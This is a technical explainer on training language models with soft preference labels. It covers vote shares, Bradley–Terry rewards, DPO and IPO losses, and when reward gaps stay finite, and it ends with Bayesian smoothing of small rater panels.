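# Soft preference labels: training on vote shares and calibrated preference probabilities

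## What is a soft preference label?

A soft preference label is a number between 0 and 1, attached to a pair of answers, that gives the probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second. Developers use preference labels late in training to teach a language model that can already write fluent text which answers people want. The standard training data is a large set of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two candidate answers and a hard label, which is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. A soft label replaces the hard label with a fraction, which may come from counting votes, asking one person how sure they are, or using another model's estimate.

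Suppose ten raters read a prompt and two answers, A and B, and seven of them prefer A. A dataset can record this as a majority win, coded as a single 1, as a vote share of 0.7, or as ten separate comparisons, with seven coded 1 and three coded 0. Training on the vote share is almost equivalent to training on the ten separate votes, while training on the majority win has a different effect. The reason lies in the model that relates preferences to rewards.

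### From preferences to rewards

Most preference training rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(z), with z = r(x, A) − r(x, B) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

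The quantity z is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means that A wins about 88% of the time. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), converts a probability p back into a gap, so 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. Adding five points to both rewards does not change the preference probability, because comparisons carry information only about differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, makes this point and also notes that the standard model assumes all raters have the same preference probabilities.

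A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns r. Developers fit it to hard labels by minimising −log σ(z) over all comparisons, with the winner always in first place. They then train the language model π to earn high reward without straying far from a reference model π₀, which is normally the same model as it stood before this stage:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

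The KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' output distributions are, and β sets the price of that distance. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / C(x)

Here C(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best model is thus the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The smaller β is, the stronger the scaling.

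Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from this solution and cuts out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log C(x). The term with C(x) is awkward, since computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of B from the reward of A. What remains is z = βm, where m is the log-ratio margin:

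m = log(π(A | x)/π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x)/π₀(B | x))

The margin m measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of A than of B. Substituting βm into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss, −log σ(βm), where A is again the winner. This makes training a language model on preferences an ordinary classification problem.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) keeps the margin but drops the logistic function. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) worried that hard labels push the DPO margin up without limit, whatever the value of β. Their squared loss, (m − 1/(2β))², gives the winner's margin a fixed, finite target, which is 5 when β = 0.1.

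### A warning about β

Throughout, z includes β and m does not. The soft label is p, and ε is either a smoothing rate, the probability mass that a method moves to the losing answer, or a flip rate, the assumed chance that a recorded label is reversed.

Notation varies across the literature. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ where Rafailov and colleagues write β, and their gap leaves the coefficient out, whereas the implicit reward in the DPO paper includes it. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) multiplies the log-ratios by β and sets the IPO target at 1/2, which is equivalent to a margin of 1/(2β) on the gap without β. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also includes β in the gap but sets the target at 1/(2β). Taken literally, that formula gives a margin of 1/(2β²), which at β = 0.1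 is 50 instead of 5. Liu, Shi and Sun use β both for the KL strength in DPO and for the reliability of an individual rater. Anyone who copies a loss or a value of β from one paper into another should first check how each paper defines β and the gap.

### Why a vote share equals the votes behind it

With a hard label only one of the two answers enters the loss as the winner. The natural extension to a fraction counts both outcomes, each with its own weight:

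L(z, p) = −p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z)

This is soft cross-entropy. It works for a reward model, where z is a difference of scores, and for DPO, where z = βm. Some papers, including *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization*, call the DPO version conservative DPO. In this report, conservative DPO means only the special case where every pair has the same target, 1 − ε.

Since log σ(z) − log σ(−z) is simply z, the loss simplifies to

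L(z, p) = log(1 + e^z) − pz

The label now appears once, multiplied by z. The loss is linear in p, and its slope with respect to the gap is σ(z) − p. For the ten raters, a vote for A contributes a slope of σ(z) − 1 and a vote for B contributes σ(z). Averaging seven of the former and three of the latter gives σ(z) − 0.7, exactly what the single label 0.7 gives. A negative slope means that training raises the gap:

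| Record of the pair | Stored labels | Average slope at z = 0 | Average slope at z = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority win | one 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Vote share | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Separate votes | seven 1s, three 0s | −0.2 | 0 |

At a gap of 0.85 the vote share and the separate votes both stop pushing, and the majority label carries on.

Training on individual votes, each entered as its own row, is equivalent to training on vote shares only if both formats give each pair the same relative weight. Ten votes entered as ten rows give a pair ten times the weight of a pair with a single vote. If every pair has ten votes, this only rescales the learning rate. If the counts vary, a developer who wants the two formats to match must either average the votes within each pair or weight each vote share by its number of votes.

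The same equality holds for IPO, which uses a squared loss. Seven squared losses with target 1/(2β) and three with target −1/(2β) average, up to a constant, to one squared loss with target (2p − 1)/(2β). For p = 0.7 and β = 0.1, this target is a margin of 2. The equality fails for losses that put the label inside the logarithm, such as geometric DPO, which multiplies the gap by 2p − 1.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove a more general version in which raters can answer on any scale of numbers between 0 and 1, provided that their answers average out to the population's true preference probability. The expected cross-entropy is then the same whichever scale they use. For example, if 80% of the population prefers A, raters restricted to 0, 0.5 and 1 meet the condition if they answer 0.5 in 40% of cases and 1 in the other 60%. The result depends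 heavily on this condition, which a bias shared by the raters would violate. With finite data, the choice of scale does matter, because finer labels reduce the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem, as the same paper proves. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of models can fit pure noise, and a lower value gives a tighter guarantee on new data.

The equality also holds only on average, while training takes small random steps. A developer who draws one of the ten votes at each step gets the right slope on average, with a variance of p(1 − p), or 0.21 for this pair. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested whether this extra noise does harm. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 pictures that many people each sorted into categories, and scored the predictions by cross-entropy against the full distribution of human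 answers, where lower is better. Training on the fractions scored 0.510, and drawing a fresh vote for each picture in every pass scored 0.505, a difference easily explained by chance. Training on majority labels scored 0.728. With only five votes per picture, drawing votes did somewhat better than using fractions (0.560 against 0.586), and it did better in all five training runs.

Two of their control experiments make the result more convincing. When they shuffled the vote distributions among the pictures, accuracy fell to 12%, so the benefit depends on matching each picture with its own votes and cannot come from noise alone. When they kept each drawn vote fixed for 50 passes before drawing again, the score worsened from 0.503 to 0.669. Whole-number labels therefore do no damage as long as the dissenting votes keep appearing. The experiments used pictures with ten categories rather than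 pairs of answers, but the algebra is the same for two outcomes.

### What the majority vote throws away

The probability that a majority of raters prefers A differs from the probability that a single rater does. If each rater independently prefers A with probability 0.7, a majority vote of ten raters will favor A about 90% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. A model that fits majority labels perfectly will therefore predict 0.9 for such pairs, and its predictions will become more extreme as the number of raters rises.

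*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on all the votes with training on majority labels in logistic regression. A model fitted to all the votes is calibrated, so when it gives a response a 0.7 probability of being preferred, raters prefer that response 70% of the time. A model fitted to majority labels still learns which response raters tend to prefer, but its coefficients are too large by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of raters. In preference training the coefficients correspond to reward gaps, so training on majority labels exaggerates how much better the winning responses are.

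The same analysis also gives a reason to use majority votes when the logistic curve it assumes does not describe the raters correctly, for instance because raters differ in how sharply they respond to quality. In that case, the direction that the all-votes model learns stops improving as raters are added, while the majority-vote estimate keeps improving. Someone who distrusts the model of the raters may reasonably prefer the majority label if they only need to know which answer is better, but not if they need the size of the gap.

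The difference between the two kinds of label can be missed if only accuracy is measured. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared them on three classification datasets. Fractional labels brought predictions 32% closer to the human distribution on average, as measured by KL divergence. Accuracy did not change reliably on two of the datasets, but it rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the third, which has 100 annotators per example.

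### Fractions at the start, then mostly winners

Modern preference training has used fractional labels from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They stored each judgement as a probability distribution over the two clips. A clear preference put all the probability on one clip, and a tie put half on each. They left out pairs that the rater could not compare. The loss was soft cross-entropy, with an allowance for raters who sometimes answer at random. In practice the labels took only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) let raters enter values in between, such as 0.87, although the graded labels in their algorithm came from a simulated rater with access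 to the true reward.

Language-model training, by contrast, has mostly used only which response won. The DPO dataset format has fields for the winner and the loser, but none for the degree of preference. Developers who collected more detail often discarded it. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, raters for Meta's Llama 3 graded each preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", but the training pipeline merged the top two levels and dropped every comparison in the lower two. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) finds that current methods still largely ignore such grades.

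Fractional labels returned under the name "soft preference labels" in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization*, which defines them as estimates of the true preference probability, for example the average of several binary votes. Public datasets that keep individual judgements, such as HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref, now make this averaging possible. The result depends on how ties and strength of preference are counted. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a MultiPref tie as half a vote for each side, and ignores strength by counting "clearly better" and "slightly better" as one full vote each. Four raters who answer "A clearly", "A slightly", "tie" and "B slightly" would produce a label of 2.5/4, or 0.625.

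### Three meanings of 0.7

A label of 0.7 does not explain why three raters chose B.

The three people who chose B may disagree with the other seven. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability in this sense, where each person has a definite preference and the randomness comes from who is asked. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) adopt the same reading in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* and try to learn a collection of reward functions of which 70%, by weight, rank A above B. If this is what the fraction means, it contains no noise to remove. Singh and colleagues call the distribution of votes the correct learning target where people legitimately disagree.

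A fraction can also express one person's doubt. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes between soft labels that developers compute from many hard votes and those they elicit directly by asking each annotator for a probability. But raters seldom give probabilities. They tick grades such as "slightly better", which have no obvious numerical value. A rater can be quite certain that A is slightly better, in which case the difference in quality is small but the probability that A is better is close to 1. *Beyond Binary Preferences* similarly objects that treating grades as soft labels is a heuristic, with no model of how people choose a grade. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest instructing raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that answer. This gives the label a definite value, but raters now have to forecast other people's opinions,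 and they may be bad at it.

Finally, the three votes for B may be mistakes. Cao and colleagues mention fatigue as a likely cause after long sessions. If each vote is reversed with probability ε, a true preference probability p produces an expected vote share of (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). A share of 0.7 therefore fits a population that splits 70 to 30 and makes no errors, one that splits 75 to 25 with an error rate of 10%, or one in which everybody prefers A and 30% of the votes are wrong. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh distinguish research on noisy labels, which aims to recover the correct answer despite errors, from training on annotator distributions, which treats the spread of answers as the thing to learn.

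Soft cross-entropy has the slope σ(z) − 0.7 in all these cases, although the right target might be 0.7, 0.75 or 1. Choosing the right target requires information that the label doesn't contain. Asking the same raters to compare the same pair again would provide some of it. Raters with a settled preference for B will choose B again, most of those who misclicked will not, and those who were torn may choose either. A second round can therefore reveal settled disagreement, but it does not separate doubt from error.

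## Does a fractional label keep the reward gap finite?

A fractional label keeps the reward gap finite as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1. With a label of 0.7, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.85, whereas with a label of 1 it keeps falling as the gap grows. When a dataset contains many pairs, whether the gaps stay finite also depends on which responses the raters compared with each other.

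### The best gap for one pair

The slope of soft cross-entropy, σ(z) − p, is zero where σ(z) = p. The second derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is positive at every gap, so this point is the only minimum:

z* = log(p/(1 − p))

This is the logit of the label, which is finite whenever 0 < p < 1. At p = 1 the slope is σ(z) − 1, which is negative at every finite gap, so the loss keeps falling toward zero as the gap grows but never reaches it.

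In DPO the gap is z = βm, so the best log-ratio margin is logit(p)/β. The table gives this margin for β = 0.1, next to the margin that IPO aims at with the same label and the same β:

| Label p | Best gap z | DPO margin m | IPO margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 5 |

The DPO margins are finite but can be large. A margin of m multiplies the odds of A against B by e^m relative to the reference model, so a perfect fit multiplies them by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is about 4,800 for a label of 0.7 and about 3.5 billion for a label of 0.9. The change per token is much smaller in a long answer. If A has 200 tokens and the whole change falls on A, the margin of 22 for a label of 0.9 raises each token's probability by about 12% on average.

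Under a hard label, the optimal gap is infinite, but the gap stays finite throughout training. The slope shrinks roughly as e^(−z), so a gap that can move freely grows only with the logarithm of the training time, and getting from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as getting to 5. A developer who stops early therefore gets finite gaps with hard labels too, but their size depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, whereas with a soft label the size of the gap after long training depends on the data.

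In a short run, training on a label close to 1 is much like training on a label of exactly 1. At a gap of 2, the slope is −0.12 for a label of 1 and −0.11 for a label of 0.99. The difference matters only as the gap approaches 4.6, where the slope for the 0.99 label reaches zero while the slope for the label of 1 is still negative.

The result also depends on the loss. Geometric DPO, which uses the label as a weight, has no finite optimum for any label above 0.5.

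### Why IPO stays finite even at p = 1

IPO replaces the logit with a linear function of p, (2p − 1)/(2β). This soft target is zero for an even split and 1/(2β) for a unanimous vote. Cho, Park and Lee (2024) point out in *VPO* that it grows in proportion to the strength of the preference.

The straight line comes from IPO maximising the average preference probability, which can't exceed 1. DPO and ordinary reward-based training in effect maximise the average logit of that probability, which has no upper limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate this with two answers, A and B. Everyone prefers A, and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. A random opponent is therefore equally likely to be A or B, so A wins with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, counting a contest between identical answers as even. Dividing the difference of 1/2 by β gives the target of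 1/(2β).

The drawback of IPO is that its margin no longer corresponds to a Bradley–Terry probability. In DPO, multiplying the margin by β and applying σ recovers the label. Doing the same with the IPO margin of 4 for a label of 0.9 gives about 0.6. The IPO margin also rises only from 4 to 4.9 when the label goes from 0.90 to 0.99, although the odds become eleven times as high.

### The overfitting argument

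Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues base their case against DPO on unanimous pairs. Because the best reward gap for such a pair is infinite, the optimal language model gives the losing answer a probability of zero for every β, and the KL penalty has no effect. Small samples make unanimous pairs common. Even if 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time, and the dataset will record a preference probability of 1. They argue that separate reward models suffer less from this because developers regularise them, which keeps their rewards far short of infinite. This underfitting keeps the final model near the reference, a protection DPO lacks because it has no separate reward model.

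The experiments support the argument only on a very small scale. A model with three possible answers was trained for 18,000 steps on one comparison per pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO put all the probability on the top answer at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large.

Fractional labels restore the influence of β without changing the loss function. If two answers, A and B, are equally likely under the reference model and the label for A is 0.9, the fitted model gives A a probability of 0.9 with β = 1 but only 0.55 with β = 10. With a hard label, A's probability would end up at 1 in both cases.

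But some pairs do have a preference probability of 1. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes this point about mathematical reasoning, where one solution is correct and the other is wrong. It adds that the two solutions often share many tokens, so pushing the wrong one's probability towards zero can damage the model in general. More raters would not help, since competent raters would all agree. A developer who wants a finite gap has to choose a fraction below 1 that no vote supports, or use another loss.

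### From one pair to a graph of comparisons

Suppose a prompt has several answers, each with its own freely adjustable reward. If the answers split into groups and raters never compared answers from different groups, the data contain no information about how the groups rank against each other. Adding five points to every reward in one group would leave the loss unchanged.

For hard labels, each line in the graph needs an arrow from the winner to the loser, or arrows both ways if each answer won at least once. A unique finite Bradley–Terry fit exists if and only if one can follow the arrows from any item to any other, a property called strong connectivity. It is not enough for the graph to be connected when the arrows are ignored. Sets of rewards that differ only by a constant count as the same fit. L. R. Ford gave this condition in 1957, in *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons*.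 Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, state it in an equivalent form: however one divides the items into two groups, some item in the first group must have beaten some item in the second.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a group of answers has never lost to an answer outside it. Raising all the rewards in the group by the same amount leaves the gaps within it unchanged and improves the fit of every comparison between an answer in the group and an answer outside it. Further increases always improve the fit, so no finite set of rewards is best.

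A label p strictly between 0 and 1 gives A a share p of a win and B the rest, so the line between them has arrows in both directions. If every label is fractional, every connected graph is therefore strongly connected. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) state the condition in terms of nonnegative weights in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*. It depends only on which weights are above zero, so fractional wins count the same way as whole ones.

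The same conclusion follows directly from the loss. For a fractional label, L(z, p) goes to infinity as z goes to plus or minus infinity. In a connected graph, if the gap between any two rewards grows without bound, so does the gap for at least one compared pair, and the total loss goes to infinity.

A dataset can mix hard and fractional labels, and whether a hard label makes a reward gap infinite depends on its place in the comparison graph. If A beats B with a share of 0.7 and B beats C unanimously, with no other comparisons, C never wins and its reward falls without limit. If instead A beats B unanimously and each of them beats C with a share of 0.7, the fit is finite because B sometimes beats C and C sometimes beats A. The optimal reward gap between A and B is then about 1.66, which corresponds to a preference probability of 84%, even though all the raters preferred A.

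### Typical preference datasets

Preference data usually have two answers and one comparison per prompt, so the comparisons don't form a well-connected tournament. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse this case, assuming that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model can set the probability of each answer separately. They prove that every global optimum of hard-label DPO has an infinite margin on every pair, for any β. A smaller learning rate or a different β can slow the margin's growth but doesn't make the optimum finite. With fractional labels, each isolated pair has a finite optimum at logit(p).

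Real networks share parameters across pairs, so the assumption of separate probabilities is unrealistic, but a simple scaling argument still applies to reward models. If a reward model ranks every hard-labelled pair correctly, each doubling of its rewards lowers the loss further. Statisticians know the same problem in logistic regression, and Butler and Whelan point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of logistic regression. Fractional labels give some weight to the losing answer in every pair, and that part of the loss grows with the gap, so repeated doubling eventually raises the total loss.

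This gives a bound that holds for any architecture. Soft cross-entropy is at least |z| times the smaller of p and 1 − p. Before DPO training, every gap is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69, per pair. If all the labels lie between 0.1 and 0.9, a model whose average loss is no higher than that must have an average absolute gap below 7. The bound covers only the average over the training pairs, so the gap on an individual pair can still overshoot the logit of its label, and pairs outside the dataset have no bound.

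Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and training with a separate reward model have the same optimal language model, even when the Bradley–Terry assumption is false, provided that the reward loss has a minimum at finite rewards. Fractional labels on a connected graph satisfy this condition, which hard labels often break.

Fisch and colleagues get finite targets in a different way. They train a reward model, compute its reward gap for each pair, and train the language model to match that gap with a squared loss. Any finite reward gap corresponds to a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so for an isolated pair, the best margin is the same one a soft label with that probability would produce.

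### A chain and a cycle

Finite gaps can still become large when comparisons form a chain. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each with a share of 0.9, and that raters compared no other pairs. The model can fit all three labels exactly, with a reward gap of 2.2 for each pair. The gaps add up, so A's reward is 6.6 above D's, and the predicted share for A over D is 729/730, or 99.9%. At β = 0.1, the log-ratio margin between A and D is 66, larger than for any label in the earlier table except 1.

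A direct comparison only partly corrects such a forecast. If raters compare A with D and 95% prefer A, the best fit lowers the gap between A and D from 6.6 to 5.3, which still predicts a share of 99.5%. It also lowers the predicted share for each link of the chain to 85%. The new label has so little effect because the slope of its loss, σ(z) − p, can never exceed 1 − p, which is 0.05 here, however large the gap is.

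IPO has a different problem with chains. Fisch and colleagues show that adding comparisons that agree with a chain can shrink the margin between its top and bottom answers. For four answers in a fixed order, with β = 0.1 and hard labels on only the three neighbouring pairs, that margin is 15. If raters also label the other three pairs, and all agree with the order, it falls to 7.5, because IPO's target margin is 5 for every pair, no matter how far apart the two answers are in the order.

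Shares can also contradict each other. For example, A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with a share of 0.7. If each answer has its own reward and all pairs count equally, soft cross-entropy is lowest when each answer's predicted shares add up to the same total as its recorded shares. Every answer in the cycle has a total of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Only equal rewards reproduce these totals, so all three gaps are zero and the model predicts an even split for every pair. Three hard labels in a cycle give the same result, since each answer has one win and one loss.

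The fitted rewards are the same for the cycle as for three pairs on which raters had no opinion. Yet a cycle can arise from raters with clear preferences. If a third of them rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a share of two thirds. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of these three majorities, so the shares from a single group of consistent raters can sum to at most 2. Three 0.7 shares sum to 2.1, so either some raters contradicted themselves or different people judged different pairs.

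The rule about totals also casts doubt on an example that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use against DPO. Of four answers, the fourth beats each of the others with a share of 0.75. The first has a share of 0.99 against the second but only 0.25 against each of the third and fourth. They report that DPO with β = 0.1 picks the first answer because of the 0.99 share. But the fourth has a total of 2.25 and the first only 1.49, so the optimum of the soft loss, with all pairs weighted equally, must rank the fourth highest. That optimum would predict a share of only about 0.63 for the pair recorded at 0.99. Sampling noise or incomplete training may explain the reported choice.

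### Both answers can become less likely

The reward gap in DPO depends only on how the ratio of A's probability to B's has changed from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives each of them a probability of 0.25, with β = 1 and a label of 0.7. A trained model that gives A 0.35 and B 0.15 fits the label exactly, but so does one that gives them 0.007 and 0.003 and gives the remaining 99% to other responses.

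Fisch and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with hard labels. In their setting of isolated pairs, the optima of the DPO loss include models that put nearly all the probability on answers absent from the data and almost none on the preferred ones. They also examine a bag-of-words model, where an answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. In that model, DPO shifts probability towards answers that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the winner from the loser.

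A small example shows how much a soft label helps. Let the vocabulary consist of four equally likely words, and let raters compare "we can help" with "we can refuse". DPO then raises the weight of "help" and lowers that of "refuse" by the same amount. A fractional label leaves the direction of this change as it is and only determines where it ends:

| Loss and label | Margin m | Probability of "we can help" | Probability of "help help help" |
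|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Soft DPO, p = 0.7, β = 1 | 0.85 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Soft IPO, p = 0.7, β = 0.1 | 2 | 2.1% | 15% |
| Soft DPO, p = 0.7, β = 0.1 | 8.5 | 0.02% | 92% |
| Hard-label DPO, any β | infinite | 0 | 100% |

With β = 0.1, a moderate label of 0.7 makes the preferred answer about 80 times less likely than before. The model fits the label exactly with a finite margin, but it is useless. Language models are far more flexible than a bag-of-words model, so these numbers don't apply to them, but the example shows that a finite margin can still be too large. A developer who cares about the absolute probability of good answers has to control it separately. Fisch and colleagues propose a penalty that grows as the model lowers the probability of answers that the reference model would produce.

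### Answers that no rater has seen

Probability removed from A and B must go to other answers, and the loss does not determine which ones. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that IPO has the same weakness. If the reference model can produce three answers and the data compare only two, every model with the right probability ratio between those two is optimal, whatever probability it gives the third. The original problem of maximising reward under a KL penalty does have a unique solution, but finding it requires a reward for the third answer, which the data do not provide. In practice, the outcome depends on how the network generalises and on the path training takes.

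More precise fractions can't solve this, because the missing information is about other answers. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) explain that the known guarantees for DPO depend on how well the data cover the answers of every model that training might produce. Their method trains several models on separate parts of the data and favors answers the models agree on. For a simplified setting with a separate parameter for each answer, they prove a guarantee that requires good coverage for only one model.

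### Small changes near 0 and 1

The logit is steepest near 0 and 1. Its derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at an even split, 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99. Raising a label from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the best gap by 0.04, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it by 2.3, as much as going from 0.50 to 0.91. At β = 0.1, going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the odds of A against B by about ten billion. The same change raises IPO's target margin only from 4.9 to 4.99.

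The loss is also nearly flat in this region. If the model overshoots the target gap by 2.3, the loss rises by just 0.014 at a label of 0.99, compared with 0.37 at a label of 0.7. When labels are close to 1, the target gap therefore depends heavily on the label's third decimal place, and the loss does little to keep the model near that gap.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how this affects pairs outside the data. In their example, the data give A a share of 0.99 against B, and B a share of 0.02 against C. Two models learn the second share exactly but miss the first by 1% in opposite directions, at 0.9999 and 0.9801. For A against C, which neither model has seen, the first model predicts 0.995 by the Bradley–Terry formula (the paper prints 0.96), and the second predicts an even split. The two strong preferences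 have logits of opposite sign that nearly cancel, so a small error in either share can change the prediction a lot. When strong preferences point the same way, as in the chain from A to D, the predicted share stays close to 1, although the reward gap is just as sensitive.

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested the effect on a language model by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The second beat the third in a share of comparisons that varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and no example compared the first with the third. Each example had a hard label, but the mixture amounts to a fractional label for each pair compared. The model's preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Some of the large swings occurred where the theory does not predict them.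 Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute these to the model's existing biases and to optimisation difficulties. The experiment is therefore better evidence that trained models can be unstable than that the logit causes the instability.

Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must choose between representing strong preferences faithfully and keeping predictions for unseen pairs stable. They suggest that strong preferences may suit a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, while a general-purpose model may do better with weakened ones. Moving a label from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers the optimal reward gap from 4.6 to 2.9 and makes it about a fifth as sensitive to further errors in the label, but the model will then understate how strongly raters prefer the winner.

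## How should a few votes become a probability?

A vote share based on only a few votes is a poor estimate of the preference probability. If 80% of people prefer A, panels of three raters are unanimous 52% of the time, panels of five 33% and panels of ten 11%. Each unanimous panel again implies an infinite reward gap, although the true preference corresponds to a gap of 1.39. A developer who wants finite gaps from small panels needs a rule that moves the shares towards an even split.

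### Imaginary votes

Vote-based Preference Optimization (VPO), which Cho and colleagues proposed in 2024 and published in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, takes the rule from Bayesian statistics. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what one believes about the preference probability before seeing any votes. The prior is a Beta(c, c) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5 because the order of the two answers is arbitrary. After v₁ votes for A and v₂ for B, the distribution becomes Beta(v₁ + c, v₂ + c), and VPO uses its mean as the soft label:

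p = (v₁ + c)/(v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

This amounts to adding c imaginary votes to each side. The best reward gap is then log((v₁ + c)/(v₂ + c)), which is finite for every possible count. With c = 1:

| Votes | Raw share | Gap from raw share | VPO target | Gap from VPO target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:0 | 1 | infinite | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 5:0 | 1 | infinite | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| 4:1 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
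| 14:9 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 15:14 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 101:9 | 0.92 | 2.42 | 0.91 | 2.32 |

The last three rows are examples from Cho and colleagues. They say the target for 14:9 is moderate because so few votes provide little evidence, but the raw share is already 0.61, so the prior has almost no effect there. The prior does matter for panels of three or five. The targets in these rows differ from DPO's target of 1 because they use vote shares.

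A unanimous panel of n raters gets a gap of log((n + c)/c). With c = 1, this is 0.69 for a single vote, 1.39 for three, 2.40 for ten and 4.62 for a hundred.

Cho and colleagues considered drawing a new probability from the Beta distribution at every training step, but chose the mean because it makes training more stable. Soft cross-entropy is linear in p, so the loss at the mean equals the expected loss over the whole distribution.

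### Choosing c

A smaller c keeps the target closer to the raw share. For a 3:0 vote, c = 0.5 gives a target of 0.88 and a gap of 1.95, while c = 5 gives a target of 0.62 and a gap of 0.47. A small c suits a dataset in which most pairs have a clear favorite, and a large c suits one with many near-ties. Setting c = 1 treats every preference probability as equally likely before any votes are seen. Cho and colleagues use this value throughout and report that it worked best.

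A developer can also estimate c from how often raters agree. The VPO target is the probability that the next rater will choose A, so after one vote for A, it is the probability that a second rater agrees with the first, (1 + c)/(1 + 2c). An agreement rate of 75% gives c = 0.5, two thirds gives c = 1, and 60% gives c = 2. When every pair has exactly one vote, all the targets are equal, and VPO becomes conservative DPO, with a smoothing rate of 1/3 at c = 1.

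Any such prior can overcorrect, because it adjusts each pair as if its own votes were the only evidence about it, while a network that generalises across pairs already averages out much of the noise. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of similar pairs, each with a true preference of 0.8 and three votes. The raw shares average 0.8, and a network that treats the pairs alike will learn 0.8 from them. The VPO targets average only 0.68, so the same network would learn a gap of 0.75 instead of 1.39. Imaginary votes help most when the model can memorise individual pairs, for example during many passes over a small dataset.

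Some evidence supports a light prior. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained classifiers on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes per item on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training on raw shares from ten votes per item achieved 91% of the improvement in KL divergence that all 100 votes bring over majority labels. Adding a third of an imaginary vote to each category raised this to 99%, but did not reliably improve the model's ability to tell which items people disagree about.

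### Planning for the worst case

Instead of averaging over the possible values of p, a developer can guard against the least favorable one. Suppose the true probability lies somewhere between p − δ and p + δ. The label enters soft cross-entropy only through the term −pz, so if the gap z is positive, the loss is highest at p − δ, and if z is negative, at p + δ. Either way the worst-case loss is

L(z, p) + δ|z|

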